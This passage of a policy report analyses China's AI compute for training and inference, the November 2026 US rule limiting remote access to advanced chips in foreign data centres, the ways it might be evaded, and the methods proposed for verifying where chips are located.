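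These prices show that buyers want more H200s than they can get, but not that they want them for inference. Reuters describes the H200 as particularly useful for training. Beijing's import limits also push up the price. If a Chinese developer raised its prices or restricted sign-ups, the reason would be similarly hard to identify. It might lack chips, have launched an unexpectedly popular model, or want to lose less money on each customer. Developers in any country can end up rationing access while worldwide demand for tokens outgrows supply.

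A large order for weaker chips is better evidence about inference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with US export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Slow chips are little use for training a frontier model, but they can run separate copies of a smaller model. If each card had even a third of the H100's memory bandwidth, 3 million would equal a million H100s for decode, more than the number of H200s in Hong Kong. Companies would be unlikely to spend that much on weaker hardware if they had plenty of inference capacity, although some of the cards may be for graphics or for resale to cloud customers.

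Nick Corvino takes the opposite approach in the companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, and estimates how much compute Chinese AI services use:

1. Running all of China's inference takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents working continuously.
2. Inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so the services need about 431,000.
3. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
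4. Only about 20% of all the chips that China has bought are in use at any moment, so the total stock is about 2.8 million.

This matches Zakaria's total almost exactly, but the agreement is weak evidence. Corvino gives a range of 10% to 30% for the last step, which alone moves the total from 5.6 million to 1.9 million. The second and fourth steps also both allow for idle chips. If the 20% already covers the idle time in the second step, the total falls to about 1.8 million.

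Corvino suggests that China may have ample compute for inference, while its supply of the best chips limits training. The method can't show whether this is true, because it counts only the services that companies already run, not those they would run with more chips. The 20% figure is also an assumption, so it isn't evidence that most Chinese chips sit idle.

China's need for inference compute depends more on how people use the models than on how many people use them. IAPS estimates that DeepSeek could serve over 800 million monthly users with 100,000 H200s, and Corvino finds that 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Agents need far more compute. Corvino assumes that an H100 handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour for business customers. At that rate, China's current inference compute could process about 4.6 trillion tokens a day. If agents use 10 million tokens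 per task, which is typical of tasks that would take a person a few hours, they could complete about 460,000 tasks a day with that compute, leaving none for other uses.

Demand is also growing faster than supply. Corvino estimates that worldwide token use grows about fivefold a year. If that holds for China, it would need about 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 on the same assumptions. Huawei's production, all the H200s in Hong Kong and another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would together add 1.8 million to the existing 2.8 million. Rented chips and more efficient software could make up part of the shortfall.

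### Serving more users per chip

Chinese developers have been unusually good at saving compute. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design cuts the arithmetic per token about eighteenfold compared with using every parameter. Its compressed key-value cache saves memory, though how much this helps depends on the chip.

Take the 70 GB model from the earlier examples and suppose that its cache shrinks by 90%. With conversations of 8,000 tokens, the theoretical limits per chip change as follows:

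| | Ordinary cache | Compressed cache | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 830 tokens per second | 2,100 tokens per second | 2.5 times |
| H100 | 300 tokens per second | 3,200 tokens per second | 11 times |

With an ordinary cache, the H20 is well ahead of the H100 because its memory has room for more conversations. Compressing the cache makes room for ten times as many on each chip. The H20 then reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 40 conversations, while the H100 can handle 76 before its memory is full and still has arithmetic to spare. DeepSeek's compression technique therefore helps China serve many more people with its existing chips, but it also restores the advantage of fast arithmetic, which US rules restrict most.

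These savings do little to close the gap with American companies, which can copy DeepSeek's published designs. They may not relieve a shortage for long either, since cheaper tokens encourage people to use more.

### Do the controls limit running models more than training them?

So far, the controls have probably limited frontier training more than ordinary chatbots. Training needs the best chips in large connected groups, while a company can spread chatbot users across H20s, Ascends and any other chips it owns. China's H20s alone have the memory bandwidth of nearly 1.8 million H100s. Chinese officials seem to agree, since they have been reserving imported H200s for training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models but are only beginning to handle training.

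Agents, long reasoning and rollouts need a great deal of decode, and the chips for it need HBM, which Huawei lacks. Nvidia can no longer freely sell China the H20, and the stock bought before April 2025 will age. If agents become the main use of AI, the controls on HBM and high-bandwidth chips could limit what China does with its models more than the TPP thresholds limit how it trains them. The shift to agents may already have begun, and the order for 3 million graphics cards is consistent with that.

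China clearly has much less compute than the United States. Even the top of Zakaria's range, 4.8 million H100-equivalents, is less than a quarter of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the world, and Nvidia alone is on course to ship another 23 million this year. How the shortage divides between training and inference is much less certain. A company can move many of its chips from one job to the other, so a lack of chips for training can show up as slow service for users, or the reverse. MiniMax and Z.ai devoted a small share of their compute spending to serving users in 2025, perhaps because they had few customers or because they were keeping scarce chips for research.

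## Can Chinese firms still rent the chips they cannot buy?

Chinese companies can still rent restricted chips, but no longer in unlimited numbers. Until November 2026, US law treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export, so a data centre in Malaysia or Japan could rent a Chinese company thousands of Nvidia's best chips. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence if a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. Smaller rentals remain legal, and companies can split inference across several of them more easily than training.

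### Why renting was legal

The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the legal position to January 2009, when BIS decided in an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software. A foreigner could use a program on an American server as long as the provider did not allow downloads or hand over any code, licence key or controlled technology.

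BIS gave these opinions years before large language models made rented computing valuable. Under them, a Chinese company could not import an H100 but could use any number of H100s that a foreign company owned. If the owner was a local company in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, it could buy the chips without a licence.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting, but renting would not have required a licence. The rule also would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own chips.

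A year later the Biden administration tried a much broader measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and also controlled the weights of some advanced models. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers in certain sales had to promise not to transfer the chips outside a list of 18 places, including the United States, Japan and Germany. The promise also covered giving remote access, so it applied directly to renting. If the chips in the shipment had a combined TPP above 253 million, equal to about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first export.

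Chip companies objected strongly. In its comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that officials had written it in the last days of the Biden administration without formally consulting the industry (SIA, 2025). Allied governments protested too. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

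BIS then relied on guidance. In a May 2025 policy statement, it warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a cloud company if they knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial customers. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Exporters already needed a licence to sell chips to these subsidiaries, but a subsidiary in Singapore could still rent chips from a local owner.

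Congress had meanwhile taken up the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. By the end of August, the administration was considering its own limits, according to Wang (2026) in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*.

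When BIS published its rule in November, it also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the part that applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination. This matters for rentals because the chips are mostly made in Taiwan and go to countries other than China.

### What Chinese companies rented

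The Wall Street Journal reported one of the best documented cases in November 2025. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 Nvidia server racks, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, for roughly $100 million. The customer for the computing power was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. A month later the Financial Times reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent had secured much of the capacity of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider. If each chip has roughly the TPP of a B200, Indosat's cluster was about seven times the new threshold and Datasection's about 45 times.

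Rental companies can also make smuggling easier, because they have a legitimate reason to buy large numbers of chips. US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips on to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China.

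Nvidia began to limit rentals before the government did. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, says Nvidia's sales staff verbally told cloud companies that those signing new contracts had to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Existing contracts could continue. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this, and said that America needed its AI infrastructure to win worldwide. A percentage limit restricts small providers much more than large ones, since a company with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers.

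### Who needs a licence now

Some press accounts describe the November rule inaccurately. The rule applies to foreign data centres that serve companies from countries under a US arms embargo but are located outside those countries. Johnson writes instead that it restricts sales to data centres in the embargoed countries. BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, but AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Because the requirement is attached to the chips, Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

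A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, to re-export them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if two conditions hold:

1. The chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power.
2. The company making the export or transfer has "knowledge" of this.

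A customer also counts if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. TikTok's Singapore office, for example, would count if BIS regarded ByteDance in Beijing as its parent.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company ignored obvious signs or avoided finding out. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by not asking who will use the machines. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers and check for indirect ownership by anyone in D:5 countries or Macau.

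The rule covers the chips in both tiers of 3A090 and the computers that contain them, but not HBM sold separately. It also covers foreign servers that contain a covered US chip because, as Morrison Foerster notes, BIS ruled out the exemption that often applies to foreign-made products with only a small proportion of American parts.

#### Chips already abroad

BIS also covered data centres that change customers. Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s to serve Thai banks, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba. The chips don't move, but the change of use counts as a transfer, so the Thai company needs a licence. This applies even if the owner bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

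Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be threatening to cut them off from new chips, which could deter a growing cloud company but do little to deter an owner that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a separate grace period of about 30 days if they meet certain conditions.

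The rule may not cover chips in the United States. BIS uses the phrase "data centers, wherever located", but the requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American cloud company that buys chips for a data centre in Virginia does none of these. BIS also describes the rule's target as "overseas data centers", which supports this reading. If it is right, a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in Virginia, unless another US rule or the provider's own policy prevented it.

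#### How officials will treat applications

BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. Oddly, this treats renting more leniently than buying. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for H200s sold to a Chinese company's office in Malaysia. If a Malaysian company wants to buy the same H200s and rent them to that office, BIS will consider the application on its merits. BIS may still refuse nearly all such applications, but the text allows it to approve large rentals.

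This part of the rule requires no licence for recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop shows a customer or which videos a social media company shows its users. BIS exempts them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance, which need many accelerators for recommendations. A company could later use those chips for a chatbot, which would require a licence if the chatbot had access to more than 12 million TPP. The chips' owner would have to notice the change, which may be difficult because the customer controls the software.

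#### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries it considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips, so a Malaysian cloud company may need a licence even if all of its customers are Malaysian hospitals.

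Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, can receive chips in the five countries without this licence. In exchange, they must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, but it does not let them rent large clusters to Chinese customers, because the separate requirement for data centres still applies.

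### How much computing fits under the threshold?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The count includes only the chips in the building that Chinese customers can use. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping these customers' computing power separate from the rest.

It is less clear whether BIS counts different Chinese customers together towards the limit. Its background section refers to access for "an entity", but its summary refers to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, one data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies, whereas under a combined limit the ten would have to share 758. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold and the method of counting towards it as key issues for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

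#### Training

Large training runs often achieve about 40% of a chip's peak speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 758 H100s using 16-bit numbers could therefore perform:

758 × 990 trillion per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 5.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. Those chips do arithmetic as fast as H100s, so a cluster just below the threshold could complete the same run in about five months.

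TPP measures speed, and the threshold doesn't limit how long a customer rents. A full year at the same rate comes to about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 figure in the European Union's AI Act. So the threshold allows enough compute to train a capable model of late 2024 or to do a good deal of fine-tuning, but the largest American developers use far more for their newest models.

#### Inference

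How many people the cluster could serve depends mainly on what they do with it. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100, 758 of them would process 14.6 billion tokens a day if they worked continuously, or about 8 billion if they were busy 55% of the time. Eight billion tokens a day would be enough for either of these:

- 4 million people who each use 2,000 tokens a day, or about two long answers
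- 800 agent tasks of 10 million tokens each

IAPS's figures for DeepSeek imply a similar number of chatbot users, about 6 million a month for 758 H200s. Corvino's separate figure for casual users would imply more than 200 million, so these estimates are rough. Even the highest one is a poor guide to how much agent work a cluster can do. A company would need about 125 clusters of this size to complete 100,000 long agent tasks a day.

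A developer could instead use the cluster to make synthetic data. Running continuously for 90 days, the cluster would produce about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 13% of Ord's round figure for the training data of a model like GPT-4. The developer could then copy the text to China and train on it there.

The threshold also allows more inference on some chips than on others. This table shows how many of each chip fit under 12 million TPP and how much memory bandwidth they have together:

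| Chip | Number under the threshold | Combined memory bandwidth, TB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 758 | 2,540 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 330 | about 2,700 |
| AMD MI325X | about 570 | about 3,400 |
| Nvidia H200 | 758 | 3,640 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | about 1,220 | about 184,000 |

A Chinese company that wants to generate as much text as possible without a licence would therefore do better renting H200s than newer B200s. The LPUs look exceptionally good by this measure, but 1,220 of them hold only about 610 GB, too little for a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters.

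### Does the rule reach inference?

In its summary, BIS describes the aim as making it harder for companies from D:5 countries "to train advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US government documents now use in place of AI, following Executive Order 14434.) The background section refers more broadly to "training or running" such models.

As BIS describes it, the licence requirement depends on how much computing power the customer can use and where the customer is headquartered, not on whether the customer trains or runs models. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka only to answer its users' questions, the supplier still needs a licence. The exemption for recommender systems also suggests that the rule covers running models. Recommenders spend much of their time running to choose items for users, and BIS would have had little need to exempt that work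 if the rule covered only training.

The rule therefore covers inference when a Chinese company rents the chips and runs the model itself. Other ways of obtaining inference are harder to classify.

#### Chips that are not on the list

Whether the data centre requirement covers a chip depends on the chip's entry on the control list. The H20 falls just outside 3A090, so a Japanese data centre could apparently buy H20s in bulk and rent them all to a Chinese company. The licence requirement that the US government imposed in April 2025 restricts Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China, not to Japanese companies. Together, 5,000 H20s have about the same TPP as 758 H100s but about eight times the memory bandwidth.

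There may be few H20s available outside China, because Nvidia made the chip for the Chinese market. The graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered in large numbers are a more practical option. If 3A090 does not cover these cards, the new rule does not limit how many a foreign data centre may rent out.

#### A foreign company running a Chinese model

Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Suppose a Canadian company runs a DeepSeek model on 5,000 H100s and sells the answers to customers in Canada and Europe. No Chinese company has access to the chips, and DeepSeek neither pays for the service nor controls it. The requirement does not apply here, because the computing power is not supplied "to or for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country.

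That would change if DeepSeek paid the Canadian company to run its official service, because the computing power would be for DeepSeek. The wording is unclear on revenue-sharing agreements, which fall somewhere in between. A Chinese developer can therefore have its model used worldwide without renting any chips, as long as other companies choose to run it. But it gives up most of the income and the users' data, and it cannot use those companies' chips for its own rollouts.

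#### Buying answers instead of chips

Most businesses use AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. They can't install programs on the chips or choose what else the chips do. The natural reading is that they are buying text rather than computing power, and BIS's older opinions on hosted software support this.

However, BIS covered "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a large enough API contract has much the same effect as renting. At Corvino's rate, a Chinese company that buys 14.6 billion tokens a day uses the full output of about 758 H100s. It could use those tokens to produce synthetic data or run thousands of agents. If BIS doesn't count such purchases as access, a Chinese company could have a foreign partner run an open Chinese model on the partner's chips, then buy nearly all of the tokens.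 This would come close to a rental, and officials could reasonably argue that it gives indirect access.

China has drawn this line more clearly in its own draft export controls of October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs.

#### Dividing a large rental into small ones

A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten data centres. To prevent this, BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including through digital links.

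Ten sites training a single model would almost certainly meet this definition, because they have to exchange results constantly. Whether ten sites running inference meet it depends on how the company divides the work. If it sends each question to whichever site is least busy, it is balancing workloads among them. If it assigns French users permanently to one site and Brazilian users to another, each with its own copy of the model, the sites are much less connected. Generating synthetic data requires even less connection, since the company can collect the results at the end.

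The knowledge test makes such an arrangement harder to stop. If ten unrelated companies own the data centres, each knows about its own 700 chips but may not know about the other 6,300. The Chinese customer knows the total, but the owner or the exporter would usually be the one needing the licence.

Even so, dividing rentals among smaller sites would be a poor substitute for what Chinese companies have now. Zakaria estimated that they rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, and to keep that many they would need more than 1,300 separate sites just below the threshold. A developer could assemble a few thousand chips this way, probably at higher prices and with more staff to manage them.

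SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would reverse the usual arrangement, in which Chinese companies rent foreign chips mostly for training. The shift would fit the rule, because training on one large cluster abroad now needs a licence, while a service for foreign users can run at small, separate sites. But the developers would need more chips for training in China, where good ones are scarce.

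### Lawyers, sellers and governments respond

Lawyers are worried about how BIS treats arrangements that predate the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely. The owners of these data centres could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, in which BIS said that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity. If BIS now regards some of these arrangements as violations of older rules, the owners could face penalties for business that they believed was lawful. They may also hesitate to apply for a licence, because they would have to describe in detail what they have been doing.

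The rulemaking process was also unusual. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule is 132 pages long and took effect without the usual advance notice and public comment. BIS must now enforce it and decide the unclear cases, including what counts as indirect access.

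Enforcement will be difficult because the evidence is abroad. To apply the threshold, an official has to know who ultimately owns a customer, how many chips it uses and whether other sites are working with it. A shell company in a third country can hide the owner, and a data centre has a commercial reason not to investigate. The United States can put pressure on governments that tolerate evasion. BIS says countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system, and companies could be blacklisted.

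Some sellers are reportedly already stricter than the law requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that some companies selling Nvidia chips now refuse to supply a cloud company if any of the capacity will go to Chinese customers, even a rental of ten chips. Sellers have good reason to do this, because a complete ban is easier to check than a threshold and they could lose their own supply if they make a mistake. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, so it is hard to know how many sellers have done this. If the practice spreads, Chinese companies' access will depend less on the 12 million TPP that the law allows than on whether anyone is willing to rent to them at all.

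Within days, owners put thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips up for sale, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Rental prices for the B300 fell by only about 7% in a month, which suggests that other customers are taking up much of the capacity, though many existing Chinese contracts can run until February.

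China has threatened countermeasures. It could also make up for some of the lost capacity by relaxing its own limits on H200 imports.

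## Is inference harder to track than a large training run?

Inference is harder to recognise than training, but a country needs as many chips to run AI models on a large scale as to train large ones, and a government can count chips without knowing what they are used for. In practice, the United States has struggled to keep count of chips used for either purpose.

### One large job or many small ones

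The chips in a pre-training run have to combine their results every few seconds, so the developer wants thousands of them in one place, connected by fast links, for weeks or months. DeepSeek V3's final run, for example, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 1,900 chips working together for 60 days.

The copies of a model that serve users need no such links to one another, so the operator can put them in different buildings or countries and switch them on and off one at a time.

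| | Pre-training a frontier model | One copy of a model | A large service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that must work together | Thousands or more | One to a few dozen | One to a few dozen per copy |
| Links | Fast links across the whole cluster | Fast links within the copy | Ordinary internet connections between copies |
| Duration | Weeks or months | Seconds to hours per task | As long as it has users |
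| Power | 2.7 MW for 1,900 chips, 140 MW for 100,000 | 22 kW for 16 chips | 140 MW for 100,000 chips |
| Site | One large site, or a few with very good connections | A few server racks | Any number of sites |

The power figures assume about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) think countries probably have high visibility into each other's AI projects while frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They list the consequences of inference scaling among the open research questions.

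The claim that inference is invisible is true of a single copy. An agent task of 50 million tokens, the larger budget in AISI's hacking estimates, uses about 63 H100-hours at Corvino's rate, or four hours on 16 chips, which nobody outside the building would notice. Aarne and Petrie (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Part III*, the last of three reports on hardware that could prove how its owner uses an AI chip. A violator would have to tamper with many chips to break rules on developing AI, but only a few to break rules on deploying it, though larger-scale deployment violations would take more.

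Inference at national scale is no harder to track than a large training run. Completing 100,000 agent tasks a day, even at only 10 million tokens each, would take about 95,000 H100s that were busy 55% of the time, and these would need about 130 megawatts. Spreading the chips over a hundred sites would hide them from a search for one enormous building, but the operator would still have to buy, ship, house and power all of them. National scale matters most for export controls because they are meant to limit a country's total capacity. They are much less effective against a small group running one stolen model.

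### Chips, customers and workloads

A government might want to know where the chips are, who is using them, or what they are computing. The shift towards inference does not change the number of chips in a building. It makes customers somewhat harder to track, because they can divide their work among more suppliers, and it makes the kind of computation and its purpose much harder to determine.

Whether inference is harder to track matters more under some rules than others. Officials can apply the November 2026 remote access rule without knowing what the customer computes, except when deciding whether its exemption for recommender systems applies.

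Other rules target computing clusters that resemble those used for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that an executive order of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking. The first figure corresponds to about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. A company could have run an inference service on 200,000 of them, spread across ten sites, without any site reaching that limit. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

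### Training across distant sites

The contrast would shrink if developers could also train frontier models at scattered sites. The main obstacle is the time it takes to move data between them. Suppose two sites, each with 758 H100s, train a 70-billion-parameter model together, and each processes 4 million tokens per step:

1. At 40% of peak speed, each site computes for about 5.6 seconds per step.
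2. The sites then exchange their adjustments to the parameters, about 140 GB at 16 bits each.
3. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, this takes about 112 seconds, so the chips spend 95% of their time waiting.

A connection of 800 gigabits a second would cut the exchange to 1.4 seconds and the waiting to 20%. Large companies can afford such connections, and Google said in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

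The alternative is to exchange results less often. If each site takes 500 steps between exchanges, it works for 47 minutes and then waits 112 seconds, a loss of only 4%. Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to reach the same quality.

The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 14 machines with eight H100s each, spread across three continents. Prime Intellect reported that the chips were computing 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the machines were in the United States. The run showed that the method works over ordinary internet connections, but it took only about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a 170th of the EU's threshold of 10^25,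 so it did not show that the method works for a frontier model.

Ansari (2026) warns in *Beyond Training* that training with little communication can make each site's use of computing and bandwidth look like work unrelated to AI. That is plausible for a site with a handful of machines, but one with a thousand accelerators is still recognisable as an AI data centre, and a run that needs 100,000 chips would need a hundred such sites. The developer also needs at least as many chips in total as it would at a single site, and somewhat more if the chips spend time waiting.

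Reinforcement learning weakens the contrast more, because generating rollouts is inference. A site that generates rollouts receives updated parameters occasionally and sends back text. For a 70 GB model, each update takes 56 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers can therefore spread this part of training across sites almost as easily as they can spread a chatbot's inference. As reinforcement learning grows, more of training will be as hard to recognise as inference is now.

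### Checking where the chips are

The traditional tool is an end-use check, in which an official or the seller visits the buyer and looks for the goods. It works equally well for chips that train models and chips that run them. It can show that a chip was in a certain building on a certain day, but not where the chip went afterwards or who was using it remotely.

An inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random thousandth of newly made devices, which would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised ones 63% of the time. The same mathematics applies to missing chips. If a fraction f of a site's chips has gone and the inspector asks to see n of them at random:

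chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 30 serial numbers has a 96% chance of discovering it. This holds only if the inspector chooses which chips to check and the owner has no time to prepare.

The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators the chips usually arrive inside computers, which data centres often keep in boxes for weeks or months. When Nvidia tried to inspect shipments, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China, blocked some of the checks. "They didn't want us to look at all the boxes", Huang said. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

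#### How a chip can report its location

Location verification replaces some site visits with timed signals. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Hong Kong, which is 2,600 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary networks add delays.

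The method needs a reliable way to confirm which chip is responding, and the chip must be switched on and connected. A server in a box can't respond, so signals could not have replaced the inspections at Megaspeed. Signals also can't show who is renting a chip, because an H100 in Malaysia responds the same way whether a local hospital or Alibaba is using it.

#### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The bill calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman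 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, statements by companies, and location signals as options. The bill could therefore lead to automatic checks on every exported chip or to little more than paperwork. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. This is a serious weakness because the sampling calculation above assumes surprise inspections. The bill also seems to do little about chips already abroad unless someone moves or resells them.

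Companies disagree about whether location technology is ready, and most of them have a financial interest in the answer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology themselves.

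Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. Negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence act, which almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

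#### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has started to require location checks before any law does. On 30 November, it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers prove their chips' identity and location when BIS audits them. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under* (2026). Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery.

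Bloomberg sees Nvidia's export compliance push as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The announcement came a day before Huang's first session with Congress.

The software covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI estimated the worldwide total as equivalent to 20 million H100s, so the share is probably around 1%. The new requirement will raise that share, but a chip can also disappear while a server maker, a distributor or an ordinary business has it. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

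### Identifying the customer

Cloud providers are well placed to know who uses their chips because they bill the customers. Ansari's April paper on hardware finds that providers already record the type of chip, hours of use, network layout and power draw. A rule could also require them to check who ultimately owns a customer and what the customer plans to do.

Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning as the total approaches a limit. The provider doesn't look at the customer's data or programs, and it counts chip-hours the same way for training and inference. A customer that uses 758 H100s for 90 days reaches 1.6 million chip-hours whatever it computes. The method is weaker when a customer uses several providers, because each provider sees only the chip-hours it supplies and someone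 has to combine their records.

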